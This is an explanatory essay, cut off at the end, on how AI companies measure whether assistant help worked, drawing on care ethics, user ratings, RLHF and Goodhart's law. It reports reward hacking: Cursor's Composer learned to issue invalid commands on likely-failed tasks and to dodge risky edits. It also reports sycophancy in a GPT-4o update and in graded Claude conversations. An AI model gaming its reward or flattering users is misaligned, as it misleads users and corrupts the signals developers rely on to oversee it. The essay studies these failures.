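# Checking whether AI assistance actually helped the person

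## What an assistant sees of the help it gives

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write a reply to whatever a person types. People use them for work and study, and also for private matters such as illness, money or a quarrel with a landlord. The companies behind them have to judge whether the replies help, and they do so mostly from what happens inside the conversation, such as what the person wrote, whether they pressed a rating button and whether they came back. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy, holds that care is unfinished until someone has attended to how the person received it. For an assistant, doing this is largely a problem of design and measurement, because most help takes effect after the conversation has ended.

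Suppose a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit asks an assistant for a letter demanding the money back. The assistant writes one and, at her request, makes it firmer. She types "thank you" and clicks the thumbs-up. The company that runs the assistant now has a conversation with a polite ending and a positive rating. (On claude.ai, the click also shares the conversation with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).) The company has no record of whether she posted the letter or whether the landlord paid.

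### Five questions about one letter

Asking whether the letter "helped" runs together at least five questions, and the answers can differ:

1. Did she understand it? She may have sent a letter that cites a rule she could not explain if the landlord rang her up.
2. Did she use it? She may have lost her nerve, or found a better template the same evening.
3. Did it work? Here that means the money came back.
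4. Was she better off than she would otherwise have been? The landlord may have been about to pay anyway.
5. Does she, looking back, endorse it? She may have her deposit and still regret the tone, because she needed a reference.

A tenant's letter to her landlord can work even if she never understood it. A very good letter can fail because the landlord is bankrupt, and she might still be glad she sent it.

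Endorsement is easy to confuse with satisfaction at the time. In separate research on how conversations with Claude might weaken people's control over their own lives, Anthropic counts a person as disempowered if the conversation leaves their beliefs less accurate, moves their value judgments away from those they actually hold, or puts their actions at odds with their values. Such a person may well be pleased with the conversation. Detecting the problem requires knowing what they valued beforehand or asking them again later.

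A chat log gives partial evidence of whether the person understood. If the tenant asks what "pro rata" means, her question shows which part of the letter she didn't understand, but if she asks nothing, she may have followed every word or misread the whole letter.

Whether a company can tell that someone used its assistant's work depends on where the work happens. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor improves Composer, the model that writes code inside its editor. Cursor can check whether a change the model made is still in the user's code later. Changes made by a newer version of the model survived 2.28% more often than those made by the older one, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Surviving code is fairly good evidence of use, and some evidence that the code worked. But when an assistant drafts a letter for a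 tenant, the company can't see what happens to it after she copies it into an email.

When an assistant helps a tenant write a letter to her landlord, the log records whether the letter worked only if she returns and reports it. The people who return are unlikely to be typical, since a tenant whose landlord replied angrily has more reason to reopen the conversation than one who got her money.

The log cannot show whether the tenant is better off than she would have been without the assistant's letter. This limit remains even with a great deal of data. For Anthropic's study of personal guidance, researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, including about legal trouble. The researchers could sort these by topic and examine how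 Claude had behaved, but they write that "What we can't measure from transcripts is the counterfactual": whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and whom the person would otherwise have asked. Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Two tenants' transcripts could be identical even though one might have had no letter without AI, while the other, whose sister is a housing lawyer, might have done as well or better without it.

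To protect privacy, Anthropic did this sorting with an LLM grader, a language model prompted to classify or score conversations in place of a human reader. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked for sycophancy among other things, and flagged 9% of the guidance conversations as ones where Claude had agreed or praised more than the facts warranted. Graders make mistakes, and the researchers checked a small subset by hand. Even a better grader would have only the transcript, which shows what the assistant did but not what the tenant did next. Anthropic proposes follow-up interviews to find that out.

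### What a thank-you stands in for

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The tenant's thumbs-up, her thanks and her silence afterwards are all proxies for help. Companies understandably rely on proxies because they learn the real outcome late or never. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also points out that asking people directly can disrupt what they are doing.

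Some companies already charge for AI assistance based on whether it appears to have helped. Fin, an AI agent that businesses buy to answer their customers' questions, costs $0.99 per "outcome" beyond a monthly allowance. The most common outcome is presumably a resolution, which is counted in one of two cases. Either the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory, for which "Ok thanks" is enough, or the customer leaves without asking for more help and the system assumes after 24 hours of silence that the problem is solved. Under these rules, the tenant's conversation is a confirmed resolution. Fin's pricing rules also explicitly count a conversation as resolved, and charge the business for it, when a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a human.

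If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, the charge is refunded, even in a later billing period. There is also no charge for a clarifying question that the customer never answers. But the refund misses customers who give up or telephone instead of returning to the conversation.

The same user behaviour can also be a good sign in one product and a bad sign in another. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal is whether the user writes again within ten minutes of a reply, which the paper treats as a sign of satisfaction. Under Fin's rules, a follow-up question suggests that the answer failed. Each reading is plausible for its own product, but an assistant that people use for everything from company to deposit letters has no obvious way of knowing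 which one applies.

A user's silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two obstacles to learning from what users do without being asked. The first is that the data contain no definite negative cases, because a reply without a thumbs-up may be bad, or it may be a good reply to someone who never clicks buttons. The second is selection bias, since the people and moments that produce a signal differ from those that don't.

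### The missing comparison

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the help. Nobody can observe it, because a tenant who got a letter from an assistant can't also have gone without it. Comparing her with tenants who never used an assistant is a poor substitute, since people who ask for help may be more determined, or in deeper trouble, than people who don't.

A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance. Suppose a housing charity finds a thousand tenants with withheld deposits and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether they get the assistant or the charity's usual leaflet. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including how stubborn their landlords are. If three months later 55% of the assistant group and 45% of the leaflet group have their money, the charity can attribute about ten percentage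 points to the assistant, allowing for sampling error. It still cannot tell which tenants got their money back because of the assistant. It has also measured only the benefit over a leaflet, which may differ a good deal from the benefit over a lawyer or no help at all.

Technology companies constantly run randomised trials, called A/B tests. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new model to a random 10% of traffic and the current model to another 10%, and read the results after a week. This is a sound way to estimate a counterfactual, but only for the outcome the company records. They recorded engagement, measured by how regularly people used the product and how much they used it if they used it at all. An A/B test of deposit letters that recorded thumbs-ups would reliably show which model gets more thumbs-ups, but not which model's letters worked better.

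### The same signals build the next model

Companies use proxies to train models and to decide which one to release to the public, so a proxy's faults matter more than they would if it were used only for reports to managers.

The standard way to train an assistant from human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and say which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its replies higher. The people comparing replies are usually paid annotators with no personal stake in the outcome. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" in the training data, and that someone with authority over them, such as a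 client or project manager, often chooses which values take priority.

Signals from users can supplement the annotators' verdicts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes reward signals that cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things, and says that the weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. Before a launch, it also runs small A/B tests and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Favourable results of this kind helped persuade OpenAI to release a GPT-4o update in April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users. Cursor acts on user feedback faster. It turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

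So the company may take the tenant's click as a sign that she was helped and as a point in favour of the model she happened to be using. The click may also make the next model more likely to write letters like hers. All of this can happen before the landlord has opened her letter.

### Why an optimised proxy stops tracking its target

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. People now usually state this idea, known as Goodhart's law, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

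The deposit letter shows how this could happen. Suppose that at first, people mostly thank the assistant for its better letters. Training it to earn thanks can then teach it to write letters that recover deposits, or letters that are pleasant to receive, with a confident tone and an assurance that the tenant is plainly in the right. Both earn the same thanks, and pleasant letters are probably easier to learn to write, because the thanks come before anyone has seen whether the letter works on a landlord.

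There is a simple mathematical version. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from a proxy score that equals the true quality *X* plus independent random noise *Z*. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then for every point a reply gains on the proxy, its expected true quality rises by

Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)),

where Var is the variance, or spread. With equal spreads, a reply two points above average on the proxy is on average one point above average in truth. The proxy oversells, but pursuing it still does some good. Things get worse when the noise has a heavier tail than the quality, that is, when huge errors turn up more often than hugely good replies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) works through this case. The highest scorers are then increasingly the biggest errors, the link between proxy and goal shrinks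 to nothing, and with a heavy enough tail further optimisation makes the goal itself worse.

Gao and colleagues also measured the effect. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model play the part of the humans and called its scores the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by it, holding back a tenth for testing, and then optimised a language model against these imperfect copies. The true score rose at first and later fell. When they optimised by generating many replies and keeping the one that the copy scored highest, the true score followed the curve

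*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected replies have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. On this formula the true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at α/β, while the copy's score goes on climbing. More training data for the copy improved the true score and reduced the gap. The experiment used a model as its standard of truth, so it measures only how far a copy drifts from the original. If the original were a perfect record of thumbs-ups, there would still be the distance from thumbs-ups to deposits.

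The same thing has happened in live products. The twelfth version of Meta's character model beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on real user conversations, while earlier successful versions had won between 50% and 65%. But in the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%, and how regularly people used the product barely changed. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the reward model, and afterwards kept the win rate below 65%. They could detect the problem because they measured engagement, their actual goal, separately from the reward model they used as a proxy for it. Similarly, a company whose goal was to help people recover deposits would need to count the deposits recovered.

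Cursor met a cruder form of this problem while training Composer, its coding model. Composer often issues commands to read files or run programs, and the training process at first discarded examples in which a command was invalid. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team fixed both problems by changing the reward.

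Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with among live users than in a simulated test, because people who are trying to get something done will object, and each objection works as a bug report. They say that Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the argument seems right for code, at least for faults that show up quickly. But the tenant may find out only weeks after her thumbs-up has gone into the data, or never, that her letter relied on a rule that did not apply to her.

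## Care ethics on why care must be received

If a company never learns what became of the tenant's letter, its data are incomplete, and many care ethicists would say its care is too. Care ethics developed in the 1980s through the work of thinkers such as Carol Gilligan, Sara Ruddick and Nel Noddings. Its proponents broadly hold that responsibilities come from relationships between particular people more than from abstract rules, and that these include responsibilities to meet the particular needs of vulnerable people. Several also hold that care is unfinished until the person cared for has responded to it, though they disagree about what the response has to be.

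### The phases of care

Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher (1990), in *Toward a Feminist Theory of Caring*, divided caring into four phases. They defined care broadly as all the work of maintaining and repairing people's bodies, selves and surroundings. Tronto developed the scheme in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), and part of her chapter on it was reprinted as *Defining Care* (2008).

She illustrates the phases with people who have AIDS and find it hard to get about. First, somebody notices that they may be unable to shop or cook. Then an agency takes on the problem by finding a reliable source of food, raising money and organising volunteers. A volunteer brings a meal. Finally, the person who gets the meal responds to it, and the carers can learn from the response.

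Tronto attaches a moral quality to each phase. In *Caring Democracy* (2013) she added a fifth phase, "caring with". *The Capacity to Care* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the requirement that both givers and receivers can take part in deciding what care people need and how to provide it. The paper describes this as a condition on the whole process rather than a step after the other four. The table applies the scheme to a housing charity that offers tenants an AI assistant.

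| Phase | What it involves | Moral quality | The charity and the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Noticing a need and judging that someone should meet it | Attentiveness | Staff notice that tenants struggle to recover deposits |
| Taking care of (now often "caring for") | Accepting responsibility and deciding how to respond | Responsibility | The charity decides to offer an assistant and pays for it |
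| Care-giving | Doing the work that meets the need | Competence | The assistant drafts a letter and a caseworker reads it |
| Care-receiving | Attending to the response | Responsiveness | Someone finds out what happened to the tenant |
| Caring with | Deciding together what care to provide | Solidarity | Tenants help decide what the charity offers |

Competence is the quality Tronto expects other philosophers to resist, because it seems harsh to blame a person who did their best. She imagines a teacher in a poorly funded school whose superiors order him to teach mathematics, which he doesn't know. She argues that if his willingness to try is enough, his superiors can say they have "taken care of" the problem, and nobody has to make sure the children are learning mathematics. She thinks this is common in large bureaucracies.

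Tronto's account of responsiveness asks carers to consider the other's position "as that other expresses it". This is easy to confuse with empathy, but a carer who imagines being in the other person's place may only learn what the carer would want. By Tronto's standard, a developer who reads the deposit letter and thinks "I'd be happy with this" hasn't yet been responsive to the tenant. Tronto adds that responsiveness includes staying alert to abuse, because people who need care are in a weak position and their carers can easily come to believe they know best what those people need.

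### Why care-receiving is a phase of its own

Tronto keeps the response separate from care-giving, even though a competent carer might be expected to notice how things went, because she regards the response as "the only way to know that caring needs have actually been met". The earlier phases all depend on someone's judgment of what the need was, and that judgment may be wrong. For example, the tenant asked for a firm letter, and the assistant assumed the money was what mattered. If she was about to apply for another flat, she may have needed a good reference more than the deposit.

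The carers may also have understood the need but done the work badly, as with the mathematics lessons. An assistant can write a fluent letter that relies on a rule from the wrong country. The person asked for help because she didn't know the rules, so she may not notice the mistake, but her landlord may point it out.

Care can also create problems. Tronto describes a volunteer who brings a hot meal to a person with limited mobility. Feeding her would be quicker, and the volunteer has other people to visit, but the person may prefer to feed herself. The volunteer can't properly weigh the time saved against the person's dignity without finding out what the person wants. Even successful care tends to create new needs. For example, a tenant who gets her deposit back may now have a landlord who won't renew her lease.

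Tronto does not usually count giving money as care-giving, because somebody still has to turn the money into a meal or a clean shirt. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that only drafts a letter for a tenant has given her a resource. It has left her most of the work of checking the letter, finding the courage to send it and dealing with the reply.

### Noddings and the recognition of care

In *Caring* (1984), Noddings, an American philosopher of education, defines a caring relation as one in which one person cares for another and the other recognises that care. In *Degrees of Care* (2023), Bennett calls the resulting view the recognition claim, which states that A has cared for B if and only if B recognises what A did as caring. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who builds on Noddings, also holds that an action isn't care until the other person has taken it up as care.

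Noddings and Tronto mean different things by a response. For Noddings, the person cared for responds to the carer's attitude. The response can be open acknowledgment, new energy in a project the carer has encouraged, or "a general glow of well-being". For Tronto, it is a response to what the care has done, and it need not involve recognising the care. One of her examples is a piano that sounds good again after tuning. In *Caring Democracy* she writes that a group, an animal, a plant or an environment may respond, and that other people on the scene may be able to judge how effective the care was.

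Suppose the tenant felt that the assistant was on her side, but she sent its letter and never got her money. She might well say that it had cared for her, and Noddings's second condition would be met, but Tronto would say that the need remained unmet. If instead the letter was a dull template that left her feeling nothing and the landlord paid within a week, Tronto's phase of care-receiving would have gone well, but there would have been no caring relation on Noddings's definition.

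They also differ over what follows when the response is missing. Noddings does not necessarily blame the carer, since the person cared for may be too paranoid for any care to get through, but she says the relation cannot then count as one of caring. Bennett argues that Tronto isn't committed to this conclusion, though Kittay reads her as if she were. Tronto presents the phases of care as an ideal for judging how well care went, so care that no one acknowledged may be real but less than ideal. Bennett prefers this view, partly because it lets the carer and the other person keep talking about what was wrong.

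Bennett also objects that Noddings's list of responses is so loose that it is hard to see what it excludes. If a glow of well-being counts as a response, carers can't tell which of their actions produced it and so can't learn from it. Companies that infer satisfaction from a user's next message have a similar difficulty.

Noddings wants the response to be personal because it keeps carers going. She describes how a lack of response wears down teachers and the mothers of infants who cannot respond normally. An assistant doesn't tire in this way, so this reason has little force for it. But Noddings also says that the response lets carers monitor their own efforts, and this use does apply to an assistant.

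### When the response misleads

Carers can use the recipient's response to judge whether care succeeded only if the response tracks success reasonably well, and it may fail to do so in at least four ways.

People may be grateful for bad care. Some gratitude is politeness, and some may be generosity. Noddings writes that a person who feels the absence of caring may still respond as if it were there, by an act of "ethical heroism". Others are sincerely pleased with help that was bad for them, and the early ratings of the flattering GPT-4o update probably included both kinds of response. For Tronto, responsiveness is only one of the four qualities, so an incompetent letter is still incompetent even if the person is thankful for it. Good care also requires the phases to fit together, and Bennett takes this fit, rather than anything in the last phase alone, to be Tronto's real criterion of success.

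The opposite error is to reject good care. Tronto observes that in a society that prizes independence, people often resent needing help and then resent the people who give it. But some refusals are well founded. The woman who would rather feed herself has a good reason to turn down efficient care, and Tronto mentions disabled people who expect to direct their own care while their care-givers think themselves better judges of what is needed. A refusal is therefore a reason to ask more questions. Someone who tells an assistant to stop suggesting a lawyer may be ignoring sound advice, or may have already asked three lawyers and found she couldn't afford any of them.

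Adaptation is harder to deal with, because the person's response may be both sincere and well considered. Utilitarianism judges actions by the welfare they produce, and the economist Amartya Sen objected that people with very little may learn to take satisfaction in "small mercies". Tronto concedes that the same objection is a problem for any account that infers people's needs from what their culture leads them to expect. She turns to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's theory of capabilities, which starts from what human beings should be able to do and become. If a culture holds that men need an education but that it ruins women, a woman's contentment without schooling doesn't settle whether she needed it.

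People who turn to Claude because they cannot reach or afford a professional may also be satisfied with an answer that a good adviser would find thin, because they are comparing it with getting no help. A company could use an outside standard, such as a lawyer's view of the letter. But then somebody has to decide what users need beyond what they ask for, and Tronto warns that powerful people define needs in ways that suit them. Her remedy is a democratic process in which the recipients' views count. The people the outside standard is supposed to protect therefore need to check it.

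Some people, such as infants and some people with advanced dementia, can't respond to care at all, or can't respond in words. Tronto lets others who are present judge for them, which weakens her earlier statement that the response is "the only way to know", or at least stretches the meaning of "response". This is workable in a hospital, where there are nurses and relatives. It helps less when a person is alone with a chatbot, because nobody else has seen the problem or the advice.

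These replies imply that the person's response is necessary but not sufficient for judging the help. People who can speak for themselves know best how the help fitted into their lives, so a judgment that leaves out their account is incomplete. But their account can be too kind, too harsh or too modest, so judging the help also requires some check on the quality of the work. That check matters most when the help is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

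In this part of her work, Tronto pays little attention to what would have happened without the care. Her examples of a response are a patient who feels better and starving children who seem healthier after being fed, and both compare the person's condition before and after care. That comparison is enough for the children, but many patients would have felt better in a week without treatment, so their response can't show whether the care made the difference.

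### From care ethics to AI

Research on AI has taken up these ideas. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, one risk of relationships with AI is that users may come to depend on an assistant whose makers are not adequately committed to their needs. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare roles that AI can play, such as tutor, friend and therapist, and argue that what is appropriate depends on the role. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness would seem badly designed in a wellness app but reasonable as a mathematics tutor. If they are right, the response worth looking for also depends on the role. A tutor's developers should find out whether the pupil can now do the sum, but that would tell the makers of a wellness app very little.

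Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI developed the "6-Pack of Care", the most direct adaptation of Tronto. Tang and Green (2025) introduced it in the podcast *6-Pack of Care* as the groundwork for a book. According to the institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, the first four principles are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. The other two are solidarity between communities and "symbiosis", the idea that AI should be a shared good that communities make for themselves and that doesn't seek to grow without limit. Responsiveness means that AI systems should adjust their behaviour based on community feedback, which the institute explicitly links to care-receiving.

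At Oxford in March 2026, Tang framed the fourth principle as a test of whether people harmed by a system can contest the outcome and force a repair. Tang's examples of how to do this include public logs, citizen-led evaluations, and appeals that have consequences. This goes further than *Moral Boundaries*, where responsiveness is mainly something the carer must have, because it gives the recipient the power to make the carer respond.

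Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where AI-generated scam advertisements with the faces of public figures spread widely in 2024. Tang reports that the organisers texted 200,000 randomly selected people and chose 447 by lottery to match the population. These citizens deliberated online in 44 rooms, with AI transcribing and summarising the discussions, and 85% endorsed a core package of recommendations. Within a year, advertisements impersonating people had fallen by 94%, which Tang credits to giving people a voice. But this is a before-and-after figure from an advocate of the method, and it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the deliberation, the rules that followed it or anything else platforms did that year. The case is better evidence that the public can usefully say what it needs than that its response caused the fall.

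The 6-Pack also works at a different scale from the deposit letter. A community can notice a flood of fraudulent advertisements and demand action, but a single tenant may never discover that her letter cited the wrong rule, and so never contest it. Some person or system would have to look for the harm without waiting for her to complain.

In human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, Kim and colleagues apply Tronto's phases of care to social media and find that each one stalls. In the care-receiving phase, they write, users get little sign of whether efforts to help are working or what needs remain. The researchers suggest designs that make those effects visible. They present this as an analysis in a workshop proposal and have not tested the designs.

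In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) apply care ethics to chatbots that help people cope with emotions. They interviewed 17 people aged 20 to 25 in the United States, all with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. All but one had already used chatbots. Each person chose two of four situations, such as telling someone close about a mental health problem, and arranged cards on a virtual board to show what an AI and the people around them should do. The participants imagined eight roles for AI, many of which prepare the user to deal with somebody else. One man described asking a chatbot how to word a difficult conversation with someone, and how to get out of it if necessary. Participants also saw dangers, including that chatbots might discourage people from both giving and receiving support.

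A study of this kind records what a small group would like from AI, so it can't show how using a chatbot affected anyone's friendships. But it suggests that asking users whether they feel better may be the wrong question. If the point of the chat was to prepare for a conversation with a parent, the evidence that care was received is in how that conversation went.

### Whether software can care at all

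Although she co-wrote the 6-Pack, Green (2026) argues in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* that AI systems "do not feel, relate or care in the human sense", and that care exists in presence, trust and small acts of recognition. She fears that people who accept that technology can care will gradually expect less of care, until human contact seems optional. She also warns of "care-washing", in which a company talks about wellbeing and dignity while its products serve its own interests. She names Anthropic among the companies that have adopted this language. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes a commitment to attend to users' wellbeing.

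The objection is strongest on Noddings's account. If W is a program that has no concern for X, her first condition fails, and a user who recognises caring in its replies is mistaken. An assistant that became better at seeming to care would then cause more of these mistakes. The objection also applies on Tronto's account. She reserves "care" for cases with both the activity and the disposition, so a nursing home worker who checks vital signs and thinks of it only as a job is doing caring work without caring in Tronto's full sense. Earp and colleagues think current AI probably has no conscious experience, in which case it lacks the disposition.

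Tronto's account can include AI more easily than Noddings's can, because Tronto doesn't limit care to a relationship between two people. Different people may carry out its phases, and much care passes through institutions. Tronto's *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010) starts by asking how we know which institutions provide good care. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference* reports that at a conference in Oxford in March 2026 she urged the audience to think of AI as an institution rather than a tool. On this view a program can do part of the care-giving, much as a hospital's equipment does, while people remain responsible for noticing needs, deciding what to do about them and finding out how the care went. Similarly, Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered" because the provider shapes what passes between the user and the system.

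If software cannot care, the duty to check how its help was received falls on the people who build and deploy it, because they chose to offer the help and nobody else in the arrangement can take responsibility for it. A company that puts an assistant in front of millions of people and looks only at ratings is like the officials in Tronto's teacher example, who filled the mathematics post and counted the problem as solved. Tronto uses the term "privileged irresponsibility" for the position of people who can ignore hardships they don't face themselves. She observes that those who pay for care often feel no need to supervise it, and that recipients with a grievance then can't complain to them, because the payers didn't provide the care directly.

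This reply answers who must check, but it doesn't turn the company's checking into care, since a firm might follow up with its users purely to improve sales. That motive is irrelevant to finding out whether the tenant was helped, as long as the company asks honestly and somebody acts on the answer, but it largely determines whether she has a caring relation with anyone. Green's practical response is to seek standards that companies can be held to. Her institute is developing minimum standards for AI in caregiving with FamTech.org, an American organisation for technology in the care economy.

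In practice the duty often has to be divided, because the company that trains a model usually has little contact with the people the model helps. The housing charity could telephone its tenants, whereas the model's developer may not know that they exist. Checking can also put the recipient's privacy at risk. Green points out that the more people use these systems, the more data companies collect about their movements, health and behaviour, and that in care settings the data record people's vulnerability. A follow-up question about a deposit is relatively mild, but one about a diagnosis or a violent partner could expose the person it was meant to protect. Tronto's standard applies to the check as well, so the tenant should have a say in whether and how anyone asks her.

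## Ratings given on the spot

Most AI companies ask the tenant about her letter while it is still on her screen, which is the easiest time to ask. They put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. She can ignore them, but the company has decided when to ask and which answers she can give.

### How companies collect and use ratings

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) studied how ChatGPT gathers feedback. In May 2023, a user who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down could add a comment and tick boxes on whether the reply was helpful, honest and harmless. A user who regenerated a reply could mark the new version as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, a thumbs-down opened a list of complaints to choose from, and ChatGPT sometimes showed two replies side by side for the user to choose between. Claude and Google's Gemini had similar features.

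When a user chooses between two replies to the same request, the company gets the same kind of data that paid annotators provide in RLHF. A thumbs up or down rates a single reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that companies mostly get thumbs ratings from their users, and that standard RLHF can't use these directly. Other methods can, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on separate replies labelled good or bad.

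OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both A/B tests and training. Misleading ratings are probably more dangerous in training, where they push the model in each round towards whatever got a thumbs-up, than in an A/B test, where they can change one decision about a finished model.

ChatGPT's users also couldn't change a rating after giving it, so the tenant's thumbs-up would remain even after the landlord's solicitor had rebutted her letter. She could make the same request again and rate the new reply, but ChatGPT would probably write a different letter.

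### Who clicks

Usually, very few people rate AI assistance on the spot. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. The sample was 372 people who had used it more than ten times. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left 98% of their conversations without any rating. The researchers attribute this to people not wanting to interrupt their work.

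Users sometimes rate a much larger share of answers. Users of the rheumatology chatbots in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* rated 42.5% of 6,291 answers, and 92.9% of those ratings were likes. DoctorBot, a diagnosis program that predates LLM chatbots, prompted users for a rating near the end of each consultation. *Utilization of Self-Diagnosis Health Chatbots in Real-World Settings* reports 3,832 of these ratings, of which 57% were positive. The two percentages can't be compared to determine which system helped more of its users, because different people were answering different requests for a rating.

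Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Daily users were more likely to click the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and their own social media accounts, and warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users. The 78 people who completed the survey but reported no feedback through the interface most often said they hadn't known they could give it.

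Some people who use the thumbs seem to use them often. Of the respondents who had used them, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. That is far above the 0.6% in Google's logs, though the products differ and people may overstate their habits. If a small group of keen users supplies most of the ratings, a company that trains on those ratings is training largely on that group's tastes.

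People also comment on a fairly narrow range of things. The 152 respondents who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, say something about their own use or report a fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Only 11% of this group had ever heard back from OpenAI.

Ratings also depend on what the person is used to. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people in online technology communities about how satisfied they were with the assistants they used, on a five-point scale. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher than people who had switched to it from a competitor. The survey measured overall satisfaction rather than reactions to single replies, and people who switch may be harder to please. But habit probably has some effect on thumbs-up ratings too.

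According to a paper on how people use ChatGPT, quoted in National Review, requests for information or advice get better user feedback than requests to produce something, such as a piece of writing. ChatGPT may be better at giving advice, but it is also easier to spot a poor draft than wrong advice.

### What a click is worth

Ratings cost the company almost nothing, and they come from the person who needed the help, whereas a paid annotator has to guess what that person wanted. A thumbs-down in particular is good evidence that something is wrong.

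Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, checked this with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022. Users liked about 2% of its messages and disliked about 2%. The researchers then had three crowdworkers judge whether each message in a sample was good, and took the majority view.

| What the user had done | Share of messages the crowdworkers called good |
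|---|---|
| Liked the message | 89.7% |
| Left it unrated | 82.5% |
| Disliked it, other reason | 70.5% |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked it as off topic | 38.4% |

Weighted by how often users gave each reason for a dislike, about 51% of disliked messages were bad by the crowdworkers' standard, compared with 17.5% of unrated messages and about 10% of liked ones. The company therefore learned much more from a dislike than from a like.

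Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with about half of the messages that users had disliked. Some of those users were probably trolling, since nearly a third of participants held hostile or toxic conversations with the bot. Others may have known something the crowdworkers didn't, such as what they had been trying to find out. And some users reject good answers. DoctorBot's users tended to give negative ratings when they believed the diagnosis was wrong, like the 21-year-old who ate well and exercised and was told they had diabetes. That rating shows the user doubted the diagnosis, but only a blood test could show whether the doubt was justified. Nam and colleagues make the same point about code, where a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

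This uncertainty matters less if a low rating prompts an investigation. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital system in which clinicians score each response from 1 to 10, choose reasons such as "hallucination" or "omission" and can add a comment. The project team sorts the reports as they come in, reviews them at monthly meetings and investigates critical faults first. It doesn't matter much that only some clinicians rate responses, because the team is looking for faults and not estimating how common they are. One well-described error in a patient's record is worth investigating even if nobody else noticed it. The clinicians are also qualified to judge the answers, unlike the tenant.

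Ratings can also help train models, especially when combined with other judgments. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, together with labelled comparisons, to make GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts. Xu and colleagues combined users' ratings with crowdworkers' labels to train BlenderBot 3x, and evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor.

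A company could also ask users for more than a click. *Feedback by Design* (2026) compared ChatGPT with FeedbackGPT, an interface that helps people explain what they want changed. Participants gave more feedback with FeedbackGPT and related it more clearly to their goals. But FeedbackGPT took more effort to use, and they rated their productivity almost the same with both (3.65 and 3.63). People who only want a letter to their landlord may not find the extra effort worthwhile.

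### Failures the user doesn't notice

A thumbs-up shows at most that the person thought the answer had helped. A made-up example shows how much this matters.

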